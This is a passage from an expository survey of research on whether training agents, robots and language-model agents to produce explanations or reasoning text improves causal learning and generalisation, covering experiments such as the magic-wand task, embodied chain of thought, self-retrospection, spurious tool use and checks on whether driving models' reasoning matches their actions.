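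A stricter experiment would use sentences that mention only what the agent could already have worked out. After the failed colour experiment, the target would be "the dimension is not colour". If agents still learned the task, the teacher's knowledge of the answer could not be the reason.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Agents that learn by reinforcement can experiment during training. In their 2023 paper on passive learning, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to experiment only from recordings of someone else doing it. They compared this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook.

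Their formal argument concerns a system of n variables, some of which affect others without forming any loops. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside. In every recording, an expert first intervenes on each variable in turn,

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ)

and then uses the results to achieve a goal. The first part is the same sequence of actions whatever the causal structure, so an agent that has learned to copy it can repeat it in a system it has never seen. By the end of the sequence, the agent has the information it needs to infer how the new system works. Nothing in principle then prevents it from achieving the goal.

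The argument shows that success is possible, but not whether a network trained by imitation will use the results correctly when they differ from anything in the recordings. To test this, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues used systems of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new pattern of causes, with new strengths and amounts of noise. The agent had five steps for experiments. In each step, it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. It was then told which variable to make as large as possible.

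In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make them correlate. In the test, E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes that ran through D, so an agent that had learned "D doesn't affect E" from the recordings would fail. The agents instead earned close to the maximum reward, over five runs. Their choices also matched the expert's more often than four simpler rules did. Two of these rules relied on correlations, one repeated whichever intervention had given the goal variable its highest value, and one picked the variable whose intervention had changed the goal most.

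The task requires an agent to know how strongly each variable affects the goal, but not by what route, so a high score does not prove that the agent has reconstructed the whole causal structure. The result also depended on variety in the recordings, which contained 1,277 causal structures. When they contained 428, the agents did less well on new structures, and with 195 they did poorly.

In a larger version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered in the current episode. The agents learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations that the recordings had left out.

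Agents can learn how to experiment from recordings, but they still have to intervene at test time to discover the causes in a new system. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues also trained and tested some agents that could only watch the system before pursuing the goal, and others that could not explore it at all. Both groups did much worse than agents that could intervene, even on the kinds of systems they had trained on, though the agents that could watch did better than those that could not explore.

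#### Imitation in the odd-one-out rooms

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues then used the magic wand again. This time, an expert program tested colour, shape and texture in that order and stayed with whichever earned a reward. The agents learned to copy the program's actions and to predict explanations such as "correct, the latent feature is shape, and this object is uniquely square".

Agents that copied an expert and also predicted explanations did as well on new combinations of features as on familiar ones. Some trained only in rooms where at most two of the three dimensions had the difficult paired arrangement, but could still handle rooms where all three did. Agents that copied the same expert without predicting explanations learned and generalised less well. Each type of agent was run three times. Like the reinforcement learners, imitators trained on confounded data chose by whichever feature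 their explanations had mentioned.

Explanations helped imitators even though they already got the correct action at every step, so the benefit didn't come from making up for scarce feedback. The correct action doesn't reveal the reason for it. When the expert walks to an oddly textured object in the final trial, the agent has to connect this with an experiment many steps earlier, and a sentence that names texture makes the connection easier to learn. But these sentences also named the hidden dimension, so the objection about supervision applies here too.

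#### Language-model prompts

The objection has less force against the last experiment in the 2023 paper, which used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The researchers described the wand task in words, with three objects per trial, and gave the model four complete episodes as examples, without training it further. In the examples, the hidden dimension was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and in the test it was the third.

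The example explanations included only what the experiments had shown. After a failed experiment with colour, the explanation was "The rewarding dimension must not be color." During the test, the model wrote its own explanations, and it wrote a line of reasoning before the final choice. It could solve episodes with the new dimension when the examples included both explanations and reasoning. When they included neither, it had some success with the familiar dimensions but failed to generalise to the new one. Including only one of the two also helped, but less reliably.

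The result depended on choosing the examples well. For each condition, the researchers picked the best of ten sets of examples, judging them only on familiar dimensions. They also had the expert test all three dimensions every time. When the expert instead stopped as soon as it found the right dimension, the model did much worse with texture as the new dimension. Texture came last in the expert's order, so those examples never included a test of texture or two failed experiments in a row.

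Unlike the agents, the model could read its own explanations before choosing, so they may have helped by giving it a written record of each result. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can help a pretrained model use causal evidence, but not that training a model to explain would have the same effect.

### What observation leaves open

The recordings were useful because they contained interventions. Without interventions, data usually fit several causal structures equally well. Imagine a lamp and a buzzer that are each on half the time and are in the same state 80 per cent of the time. The lamp might control the buzzer, the buzzer might control the lamp, or a hidden timer might drive both. Each arrangement can produce exactly the same observations, but they differ in what happens when someone intervenes:

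| Arrangement | Buzzer is on after someone turns on the lamp | Lamp is on after someone turns on the buzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp controls buzzer | 80% | 50% |
| Buzzer controls lamp | 50% | 80% |
| Timer drives both | 50% | 50% |

Watching for longer would give a more precise estimate of the 80 per cent, but would not show which row is true. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, make the same point about a classifier that learns to predict labels from features. Without further assumptions about how the data arise, even unlimited examples would not establish whether the features cause the labels or the reverse. They cite the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result that observations are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. There are exceptions. For example, observation alone would be enough to recover the structure of the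 five-variable systems if all the effects were linear and the amount of noise were fixed.

An explanation can supply the missing knowledge. A teacher who has tried the switches can write "the buzzer sounds because the lamp is on", and a learner that accepts this sentence can rule out two rows of the table. But a teacher who has only watched the devices knows no more than the learner, so the same sentence would be a guess, and the learner would be trained to repeat it.

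A learner can also give an accurate account of its own reasons while being wrong about the world. Suppose the timer controls both the lamp and the buzzer, and an agent that wants silence turns off the lamp. It explains, "I turned off the lamp because the lamp makes the buzzer sound." The buzzer keeps sounding, but the explanation is faithful if this belief guided the agent's action. A test that compared the explanation only with the agent's behaviour would not detect the error.

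### Causal confusion and scale

A model is causally confused if it is wrong about what causes what, as this agent is about the lamp. Researchers disagree about whether training larger models on more data will solve the problem.

The pessimistic argument starts from variables that the model can't observe. In an invented example, a model learns from recordings of final trials in the magic-wand task, without the experiments before them. Texture was the hidden dimension in 70 per cent of the recordings and colour in the rest. The model's best strategy is to choose the oddly textured object, which will be right 70 per cent of the time. A million more recordings from the same source won't improve on this. In new rooms where texture is the hidden dimension in 10 per cent of trials and colour in the rest, the same strategy will be right only 10 per cent of the time. If recordings from the new rooms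 were added, the model would learn a different average, unless it could tell which set of rooms it was in.

Relying on correlations can become a bigger problem when a model trained to predict starts to act. A predictor can use a lamp to guess whether a buzzer is on, even if a timer controls both. Once the model controls the lamp, its own actions break that correlation.

Optimists reply that text is a much richer source than these recordings. People write about mechanisms, experiments and the difference between correlation and causation, and a model can learn all of this by predicting what they write. People also learn most of their science by reading. Few who know that vaccines prevent disease have tested it themselves. But people have spent years pushing, dropping and breaking things before they read about science. A model that can state a causal fact may also still fail to use it when choosing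 an action.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues defend a version of the optimistic view against several critics. They quote Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation and argued in 2018 that a system which optimises some property of observed data, without reference to anything outside the data, can learn only associations. They reply that data from an experiment are still experimental data even if the learner only reads about the experiment. They also suggest that explanations could provide the "reference to the world outside the data" that Pearl asked for.

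In the Chinchilla experiment, the model applied a method of experimenting to a dimension that had never mattered in its examples. This is a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim, which some have argued, that language models only recite causal facts from their training text and so won't generalise. But the task was a simple game with three possible answers, and the prompt demonstrated the method four times.

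Ortega and colleagues (2021), cited by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, showed that imitating an expert can also fail when the expert's choices depend on something the learner can't see. In the wand task, an expert that already knew the hidden dimension would have no need to experiment, so an agent copying it would learn to choose a dimension without first finding out which one mattered. The expert in the 2023 experiments avoided this problem because it had to discover the dimension from rewards that the learner could also see. Language models may face the problem, since much of their training text comes from people who knew things they did not write down.

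Further training through interaction could correct some causal confusion, and developers now commonly train language models this way. It lets a model see the effects of its own actions, but it can also teach the model misleading correlations peculiar to the new environment. Experiments would have to determine how much interaction is enough and how varied it must be. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues themselves expect active training to produce more robust causal strategies than passive training.

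### Strategies and stored causal models

Texture may determine the reward in one episode and colour in the next, so what the wand agents discover is useful only until the episode ends. The network's weights instead retain a strategy for finding the cause and some general knowledge of the task, such as what the wand does and that unique objects can earn a reward. The agents in the five-variable systems also have to work out the causes from scratch each time.

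Other agents store causal claims and use them again. Wu and Lu (2026), in *CauProphet*, describe a language-model agent that keeps a graph of possible causes and effects, with the conditions under which each relationship holds. Every relationship has a score,

L = h + (weights of supporting claims) − (weights of contradicting claims)

where h reflects how plausible the relationship seemed at first. The agent converts this to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). If h is 0 and every claim has a weight of 1, two claims in favour and one against give L = 1 and a probability of 0.73. The score rises or falls as the agent meets new evidence in later tasks.

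In a test of forecasting real events as news came in, CauProphet was right 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for a baseline agent. In another test it proposed formulas for predicting share returns. It stored the hypothesis that shares with unusually low trading volume may have higher returns the next day as an arrow in a causal graph, and revised it when later results showed that the pattern varied between periods. Because the agent can't intervene in the stock market, its results show how well trading volume predicts returns but don't establish that it affects them, since other factors could be responsible for both.

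*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) offers a closer contrast with the wand agents, because its agent tests its stored model by intervening. Causal relationships can change with the state of the environment, so the agent keeps several causal graphs, learns which graph applies in which states, and seeks out interventions that will improve the graphs.

A stored causal model saves an agent from repeating old experiments, and people can inspect it for mistakes. But it can go out of date, while a strategy of experimenting first will find the cause that applies now. The evidence from the wand task concerns only the strategy. When an agent in that task says that texture is the causal dimension, it may be right about the current episode, but its statement doesn't come from a lasting model of the world.

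### What robust behaviour implies

Although nobody gave the wand agents a causal model, their success might suggest that they must have one in some form. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem of this kind. If an agent continues to make good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, then it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem has several conditions:

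- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which its success depends. A classifier satisfies this condition, but an agent that moves objects does not.
- The best policy depends on how the environment works, so that at least some changes require a different policy.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible under every "local" intervention on every environment variable, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it or shifting it by a set amount.
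- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

The theorem holds for almost all environments that satisfy these conditions. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much an outcome varies without changing its average.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an online commentary on the theorem, outlines the proof. An investigator mixes two interventions in different proportions and looks for the point at which the agent's best decision changes. An invented example shows how this can reveal a probability. An agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. It earns 1 if the decision suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't, and it always makes the best decision. The investigator tells it that a machine will cause rain with probability q, and otherwise the weather will take its course. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance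 is

q + (1 − q)p

The agent should take the umbrella when this is above ½. If p is below ½, its decision changes at

q = (½ − p) / (1 − p)

If the change occurs at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. The investigator can then repeat the procedure with the air pressure set low and again with it set high. If the results differ, air pressure affects rain. Continuing in this way would recover all the causes of the agent's success and their probabilities, without asking the agent anything.

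If the agent always makes the best decision, the recovered model is exact. If the agent falls short by up to δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an agent can use an approximate causal model to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

The commentary criticises as unrealistic the assumption that an agent knows exactly how its environment has changed. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without this information is harder. Any agent that can adapt without the information could also adapt with it, by ignoring it, so the theorem covers that agent too.

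The theorem is about competence under changing conditions, and its proof uses only the agent's decisions, not its explanations. An agent without language could satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and so could one whose explanation head described its decisions badly. The commentary adds that the theorem doesn't show what goes on inside the agent. An investigator can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but the agent need not have a separate part that represents that model or consult one when it decides. Richens and Everitt make the weaker claim that the agent's policy contains information equivalent to a causal model.

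The theorem also doesn't show that training on reward or explanations will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn one if its training data don't determine which model is correct. If an agent can't tell from the data whether the lamp controls the buzzer, it may be unable to achieve the robustness that the theorem assumes.

The original theorem doesn't apply to the wand task, because the agent's actions change the objects. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that affect their environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment. It also shows that an agent that maximises only its immediate reward can behave optimally without learning how its actions change the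 world.

Even the extended theorem applies only to agents that can handle far more changes than the wand agents faced in their tests. The wand agents adapted to three settings of one hidden variable, in rooms that otherwise worked as they had in training. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle a smaller range of changes to still have some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. For the wand agents, this would include the connection between the hidden dimension and the object that earns the reward. Nothing in the tests suggests that their knowledge extends to a wand that works differently, or to a reward that depends on something other than the object's uniqueness.

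## Robots and language-model agents trained on explanations

The agents in the odd-one-out and magic-wand tasks started with no language, and the program that simulated their rooms generated every explanation. Researchers now usually start from a pretrained model, which can already roughly recognize a mushroom and interpret "to the left of the pot", so it doesn't have to learn these things from the explanations. Other pretrained models can write the explanations, even for tasks that nobody has described with a rule.

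The explanation head is often no longer a separate module. Chen and colleagues ran their real-robot experiments with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. OpenVLA represents each robot action as seven numbers, rounds each number to one of 256 values, and outputs these values the way a language model outputs words. One output layer can therefore produce both text and actions.

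Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced embodied chain of thought in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before each action, their robots wrote out a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the positions of objects. This helped the robots handle new scenes, objects and instructions, but a single action could take several seconds.

Chen and colleagues created similar text for a set of simulated tasks. They took the positions of the objects and the gripper from the simulator, and used Llama 2, a language model, to divide each task into steps. They then told Molmo, a model that can process images as well as text, how the robot was moving and asked why it should move that way. Molmo's answers are therefore after-the-fact justifications, and whoever controlled the robot may have had other reasons.

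### Why reasoning text helps a robot

Chen and colleagues considered three ways this text might help. Learning to produce it might improve the model's internal representations, as it seems to have done for the odd-one-out agents. The text might also act as a curriculum, letting the model learn how "move left" translates into an action before it has to work out the action from an image. Finally, the extra words might give the model more computation before it acts.

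Let o stand for the image and instruction, r for the reasoning text and a for the action. A standard policy learns to predict a from o, while a policy with embodied chain of thought learns to predict r from o and then a from both. Chen and colleagues also trained five versions that act without writing any reasoning:

- Co-training tests the idea about representations. The model learns to predict r and a from o in separate examples.
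- Reasoning pre-training tests the same idea, but the model learns only to predict text at first, and then only to predict actions.
- Reasoning dropout uses the same training as embodied chain of thought but removes a random number of reasoning steps from each example, sometimes all of them.
- Scaffolding tests the idea about a curriculum. The model receives r as input during training, again with dropout, but doesn't learn to predict it.
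- Thinking tokens test the idea about computation. A row of dots takes the place of r, so the model has more to process but no more information.

They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 3,917 demonstrations from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They then tested every policy 50 times on each of three versions of every task: the ordinary one, one with objects in less familiar positions, and one that also had irrelevant objects in the scene. This came to 121,500 trials, including tests of the thinking-token policy with three different numbers of dots. They also compared four of the approaches on a real robot arm, with 111 trials each.

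| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no reasoning text | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Embodied chain of thought | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | 70.3% | not tested |
| Co-training | 69.3% | not tested |
| Thinking tokens | 63.4–63.9% | not tested |

The dots lowered success by about 4 points, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning. But dots are an imperfect control, because they can't record intermediate results for later use the way the model's written words can.

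The scaffolding results weakly support the curriculum idea. Scaffolding differs from reasoning dropout only in that the model doesn't learn to predict the reasoning text, and it scored 6 points lower. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to produce the reasoning, which fits the finding that explanations helped the odd-one-out agents as targets but not as inputs.

Co-training is the closest match to an explanation head, but it added only 1.9 points. Pre-training added 5.4, even though the co-trained model saw twice as many reasoning examples and the same number of action examples. Chen and colleagues suspect that the co-trained model used largely separate parameters to predict text and actions, and that it learned a poor way of choosing actions before it had formed good representations for the text. The same outcome is possible in the toy model with two shared units. They add that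 a larger set of reasoning examples might lead the model to use more of the same parameters for both tasks.

These figures have standard errors of about 0.4 points, which account only for the limited number of trials. Results from a second training run could differ by more, so the small gains from co-training and scaffolding are less certain than the large ones.

Reasoning also didn't make the robots much less sensitive to changes in the scene. When both kinds of change were added to the ordinary tasks, success fell by 23.1 points for the standard policy, 22.6 for embodied chain of thought, and 20.3 with reasoning dropout. The policies trained on reasoning did better in the changed scenes mainly because they did better overall.

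#### A different ranking on the real robot

In simulation, reasoning dropout worked about as well as writing the reasoning out, but on the real robot it fell 17 points behind. The real-robot comparison used a single trained model, released by Zawalski and colleagues, with its reasoning switched on or off. The model could act without reasoning because many of its training examples happened to lack reasoning text. The gap therefore measures how much writing out the reasoning helps at test time.

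Chen and colleagues think the simulated tasks were so repetitive that the model could memorise the reasoning. The real robot had more varied training data and encountered objects it had never seen. Without written reasoning, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, but writing the reasoning slowed it from three or four actions per second to about one. Reasoning pre-training came second on the real robot, but its 9-point lead over dropout is only about one and a half standard errors.

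Results on two of the real-robot tasks suggest which features the policies may have used. In one, the robot had to put the broccoli, the spoon or the cube on a towel, and all of the objects were green. The standard policy succeeded in 1 of 6 trials, the chain-of-thought policy in 5, and the other two in 4 each. In the other task, the robot had to choose between a green spoon and a pink one. The standard policy succeeded in 7 of 8 trials, and the policy with reasoning pre-training in 3. One would expect this pattern if the standard policy chose objects by colour and training on reasoning made it depend more on shape. But there were few trials, and colour and shape didn't point to different objects, so the experiment can't establish which feature any policy used.

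### Which parts of the text help

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compares different kinds of reasoning text, which Chen and colleagues did not vary. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that also tests unfamiliar objects, instructions and textures. In some runs they first trained it on Bridge, a collection of real robot recordings. Without reasoning text, the model succeeded on 19.0 per cent of tasks without Bridge training and 25.2 per cent with it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of text added to or subtracted from these success rates.

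| Text written before the action | VLABench only | With Bridge | With Bridge and reasoning dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Reasons | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Next movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Movement and reasons | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| All kinds of text | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

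The sentences that gave reasons, the closest to explanations, did not help on their own. Describing the next movement, which is little more than putting the action into words, produced a gain of 4.1 points, and adding the reasons raised it to 5.2. Since most of the benefit came from description, the result weakens the case that explaining improves a robot's behaviour.

The bounding boxes did the most harm when the labels were unreliable. The researchers could get nearly exact positions for VLABench from the simulator, but detection software estimated them for Bridge, and a box could jump between two almost identical frames. The model then had to learn different text for practically the same image. Reasoning dropout removed most of the harm.

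More data did not solve the problem. The researchers assembled 978,743 robot recordings with reasoning text, about 2,600 hours in total. Pretraining on Bridge alone slightly improved most results for a model that wrote its reasoning before acting. Pretraining on four such datasets, even with reasoning dropout, lowered its success rate on the five parts of VLABench by 2.2 to 3.6 points compared with no pretraining. The researchers think errors in the reasoning text carried over into the actions that followed.

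They avoided this in a system called ERVLA, where the vision-language model learns to write the text but a separate module generates the actions from that model's internal state. ERVLA writes no text at test time. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the lighting, background and camera angle, it succeeded on 86.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 70.8 per cent for a version trained without reasoning text. On VLABench, the figures were 53.2 and 40.9 per cent.

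ERVLA gained much more from the text than Chen and colleagues' model did from co-training, although in both cases the text could help only by changing the model during training. ERVLA also trains the vision-language model to predict possible actions. Without this extra task, the version trained on text scored 61.9 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, lower than the version trained with no text. Learning to write the text was evidently not enough, and training also had to make the resulting representations useful for acting.

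### Learning to reason by reinforcement

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *R³* that when a task requires planning, reasoning does more than improve representations. In their system, a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, looks at the scene, reasons in ordinary language and gives a short instruction such as "move the red block left". A second model, which doesn't change during training, carries out the instruction. Most tasks involve arranging eight blocks on a simulated table into patterns such as lines and V shapes.

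The vision-language model first learned to imitate reasoning and instructions from Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model, on six tasks. It then trained with reinforcement learning on those six tasks and three more, using records that contained Gemini's instructions but not its reasoning. At each step, the vision-language model wrote its own reasoning and instruction, and a judge model rewarded it if its instruction meant the same as Gemini's and its reasoning supported that instruction. This second stage didn't require the robot to move.

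Wu and colleagues compared this with models that wrote no reasoning at test time. All of these models imitated the instructions, and two also learned from Gemini's reasoning, either beforehand or at the same time. The averages below come from the success rates Wu and colleagues report for each task.

| Model | Nine training tasks | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, instructions only | 45.2% | 31.6% |
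| Imitation after reasoning pre-training | 47.2% | 34.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning co-training | 43.9% | 33.8% |
| R³ | 49.7% | 39.9% |
| R³ with its reasoning removed at test time | 30.2% | 35.6% |

R³ did better than the instructions-only model on all five new tasks, by 4 to 14 points. On the training tasks, it ranged from 10 points worse to 28 points better, and most differences were within the margin of error. The original Qwen model, without any of this training, did better than R³ on two of the new tasks. On one of these, diag_line, Gemini and the original model favoured different types of instruction, and learning from Gemini moved the model away from an approach that had worked better.

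Wu and colleagues treat the last row of the table as evidence that written reasoning contributes to success. The reasoning certainly affects what R³ does, but part of the loss from removing it may come from the unfamiliar format. R³ had always written its reasoning during training, whereas Chen and colleagues' dropout policy had practised acting without it. The loss was 19.5 points on the training tasks but only 4.3 on the new ones. Even without its reasoning, R³ did slightly better on the new tasks than the imitation models, so some of its advantage probably came from reinforcement learning or from changes to its representations.

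In a second set of simulated tasks, a two-armed robot packed groceries. Here the model learned by reinforcement without first imitating any reasoning. It succeeded in 47.9 per cent of trials on 12 new packing tasks, compared with 38.0 per cent for imitation. The results were again uneven, and on one task it succeeded in only 11 per cent of trials, compared with 44 per cent for imitation.

When Wu and colleagues also added the positions of the blocks and the robot's arm to the reasoning, as in embodied chain of thought, overall performance fell slightly. This seems to conflict with *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, where describing movements helped. But in R³ the second model handles movement, so such details are less useful to the reasoning model, whose harder task is to track progress and recover from mistakes.

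Reasons that Gemini gave while choosing its instructions worked about as well as reasons it wrote later for the same choices. Wu and colleagues point out that this may be because Gemini was explaining its own decisions, and a model explaining a person's choices could do worse.

### Language-model agents that explain their attempts

A demonstration shows an agent what an expert did, but not what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let language-model agents find out. Their method, which they call self-reflection, has four steps:

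1. At each point in an expert's demonstration, the agent proposes some actions of its own.
2. It tries each of them, and the researchers record the result.
3. The same model reads the results of its action and the expert's, and explains why the expert's action was better.
4. It trains on producing this explanation followed by the expert's action.

Suppose an agent has to buy a shirt for no more than $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the agent's alternative is a red one for $30. The explanation would be that the red shirt costs too much, which also teaches the agent to check the budget when buying other things.

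Trying an alternative action from the same starting point is an intervention, so the explanation can refer to a difference the choice of action caused. But the model has to defend the action given in the prompt, even though an alternative might be just as good. Zhang and colleagues found that two to four alternatives worked best. With many more, some also led to success, leaving the model less contrast to explain.

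They trained three models with three to eight billion parameters on eight benchmarks, including household tasks in a text-based world, travel planning, online shopping and tool use. Self-reflection did better than imitating the expert alone in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 15 points. The largest gains were in travel planning, where success rose from 17–19 per cent to about 32 per cent. Self-reflection also helped in tests under changed conditions, such as a missing tool, which three of the benchmarks included. On unfamiliar household tasks, for instance, it raised the largest model's success from 63.3 to 72.7 per cent.

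A control shows how much the observed results matter. Zhang and colleagues had the largest model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, and then trained it on those reasons. This was worse than using no reasons at all:

| Training | Online shopping | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation with reasons written without seeing the results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
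| Predicting the results, then imitation | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Self-reflection | 58.2% | 85.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to false statements in the ungrounded reasons. The third row shows another method they tested, in which the agent learns to predict the results of each action without explaining anything. Across the 24 combinations, self-reflection did better in 13, predicting results did better in 9, and they tied in 2. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the consequences of alternative actions, and explanations may add most in tasks that require planning around several constraints.

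#### Training on explanations alone

Self-reflection also trains the agent on the expert's actions. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed this second source of learning in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. Their agent, Qwen3.5-4B, attempts to fix a software bug. It then reads a record of the attempt and writes a retrospection, which identifies an important decision or assumption, the evidence for or against it, and any lesson for next time. The model is trained to predict only the words of the retrospection, with its actions as context. It doesn't see old retrospections when it attempts new problems.

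This is similar to the reward explanations in the odd-one-out task, since the text comes after the choice and can affect later choices only by changing the network's weights. Unlike these agents, however, the odd-one-out agents also learned from reward.

Light and colleagues trained the model on 767 problems that it originally solved only some of the time. They compared the method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that favours the more successful of several attempts at the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, the original model solved 44.2 per cent. Retrospection raised this to 49.2 per cent after 20 updates, and GRPO raised it to 48.0 per cent after 40. Retrospection's lead is six problems, so its clearer advantage is speed. It reached 49.0 per cent after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO's 40 updates took 8.3 hours.

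On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, the original model solved 23.9 per cent of the problems and the model trained with GRPO solved 25.3 per cent. The paper gives two figures for the model trained with retrospection, 26.8 per cent in the abstract and 29.0 per cent in the results. When a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, was tested on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 58.8 per cent of the problems after training with retrospection and 55.8 per cent after training with GRPO.

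Several controls changed how the agent produced its retrospections:

| Retrospections | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Written by the current model, which sees whether it succeeded | 49.2% |
| Written by the current model, without the final result | 49.2% |
| Written by the original model about the current model's attempts | 47.4% |
| All attempts and retrospections produced before training | 48.0% |

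The agent apparently didn't need the final result, perhaps because it had already seen the output of its own tests. The other differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. None of these controls pairs retrospections with the wrong attempts, which would show whether the text has to fit the experience it describes.

Light and colleagues also report that the agent learned to solve problems on which the original model had failed 64 times out of 64. After training on one such problem, it succeeded 1.75 per cent of the time, and on another 3.29 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that already had a 1.75 per cent chance of success would fail 64 times in a row with probability

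0.9825⁶⁴ ≈ 0.32

and for 3.29 per cent the probability is about 0.12. The original model might therefore have had similar success rates.

Changing what the retrospections discussed also changed how the agent worked. In one experiment, the model had to explain after each success how it could have solved the problem more directly. In later attempts, the agent used 13 per cent fewer turns than one trained with the usual prompt, although training did not reward using fewer turns. This resembles the odd-one-out experiment, in which agents came to use whichever feature their explanations named. However, the agent here learned a general working habit, which is not evidence that it attended to the causes of the bugs.

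Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, label each step in a set of old attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates on retrospections, the agent was more likely to take 32 per cent of the correct steps, but only 21 per cent of the incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44 and 45 per cent. Training on explanations may therefore have helped the agent distinguish good decisions from bad ones within an attempt, though nobody independently checked the labels.

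### Which studies test for a causal feature

The experiments with robots, Early Experience and self-retrospection all test generalisation by measuring success, often in new tasks or changed surroundings. None trains an agent on confounded features and then tests it with those features separated. An agent could do better in a new kitchen because it has learned to ignore the colour of the worktop, or because it has become better at grasping cups. LIBERO-Plus comes closest to such a test, since a change of background shouldn't affect how to do the task. But ERVLA's training on text also improved its results when the robot started in a different position or the instructions were reworded, so the gain may not come from ignoring irrelevant features.

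*Spurious Tool Use* tests what an agent relies on. The researchers trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, where a web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code is useful. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. They tested the agents on each problem with and without the cue. A difference in how often an agent searched would show that it relied on the cue.

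The web-index tag raised the search rate from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent on a set of mathematics problems that the agent hadn't trained on. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 per cent without it.

The researchers removed this shortcut by changing the reward, without using explanations. The agent earned one point for a correct answer and lost half a point for a tool call that a language model judged unnecessary. The search rate on these problems then fell to 0.2 per cent, with or without the tag.

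The agent didn't learn every available shortcut. When the researchers added programming cues to the mathematics problems instead, the cues mostly had little effect on how often the agent ran Python code for factual questions. During training, the agent had improved a lot at factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics. The researchers suggest that an agent forms such shortcuts only for a tool it has learned to use well. A more competent agent may therefore be more vulnerable, which makes the problem harder to avoid.

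The effect of a cue also depended on its meaning. Programming cues placed on factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. A pretrained model probably already associates a web index with searching, so the knowledge that helps it understand explanations can also make some shortcuts easier to learn.

The same test could be applied to self-retrospection. An agent could train on questions where the web-index tag always accompanies a need to search, and write retrospections about why each search was or wasn't useful. If it then didn't search when given mathematics problems with the tag, but an agent trained without retrospections did, the retrospections would have changed which feature the agent relied on. Another agent could train on retrospections that wrongly name the tag as the reason a search was useful, to test whether agents follow the content of their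 explanations even when it is wrong.

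## Checking whether the explanation has any bearing on the action

A robot that writes "the cup is on the left, so move left" and then moves left may be acting on the words, or only on what its camera showed. Its success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers can run four kinds of check, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Compare the text with the action.
2. Delete the text and see whether the action changes.
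3. Replace the text with a contradictory one and see whether the action changes to fit it.
4. Alter the internal activity behind the text and see whether text and action change together.

Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models for driving. They receive camera images and data on the car's recent motion, write out reasoning, and output a trajectory, which is a series of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds. Researchers can compare two trajectories by the average distance in metres between matching points.

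### Matching the text to the action

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examined scenes where a driving model's reasoning committed it to the left or the right. AutoVLA ended up on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. This check may be too crude for small manoeuvres, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right.

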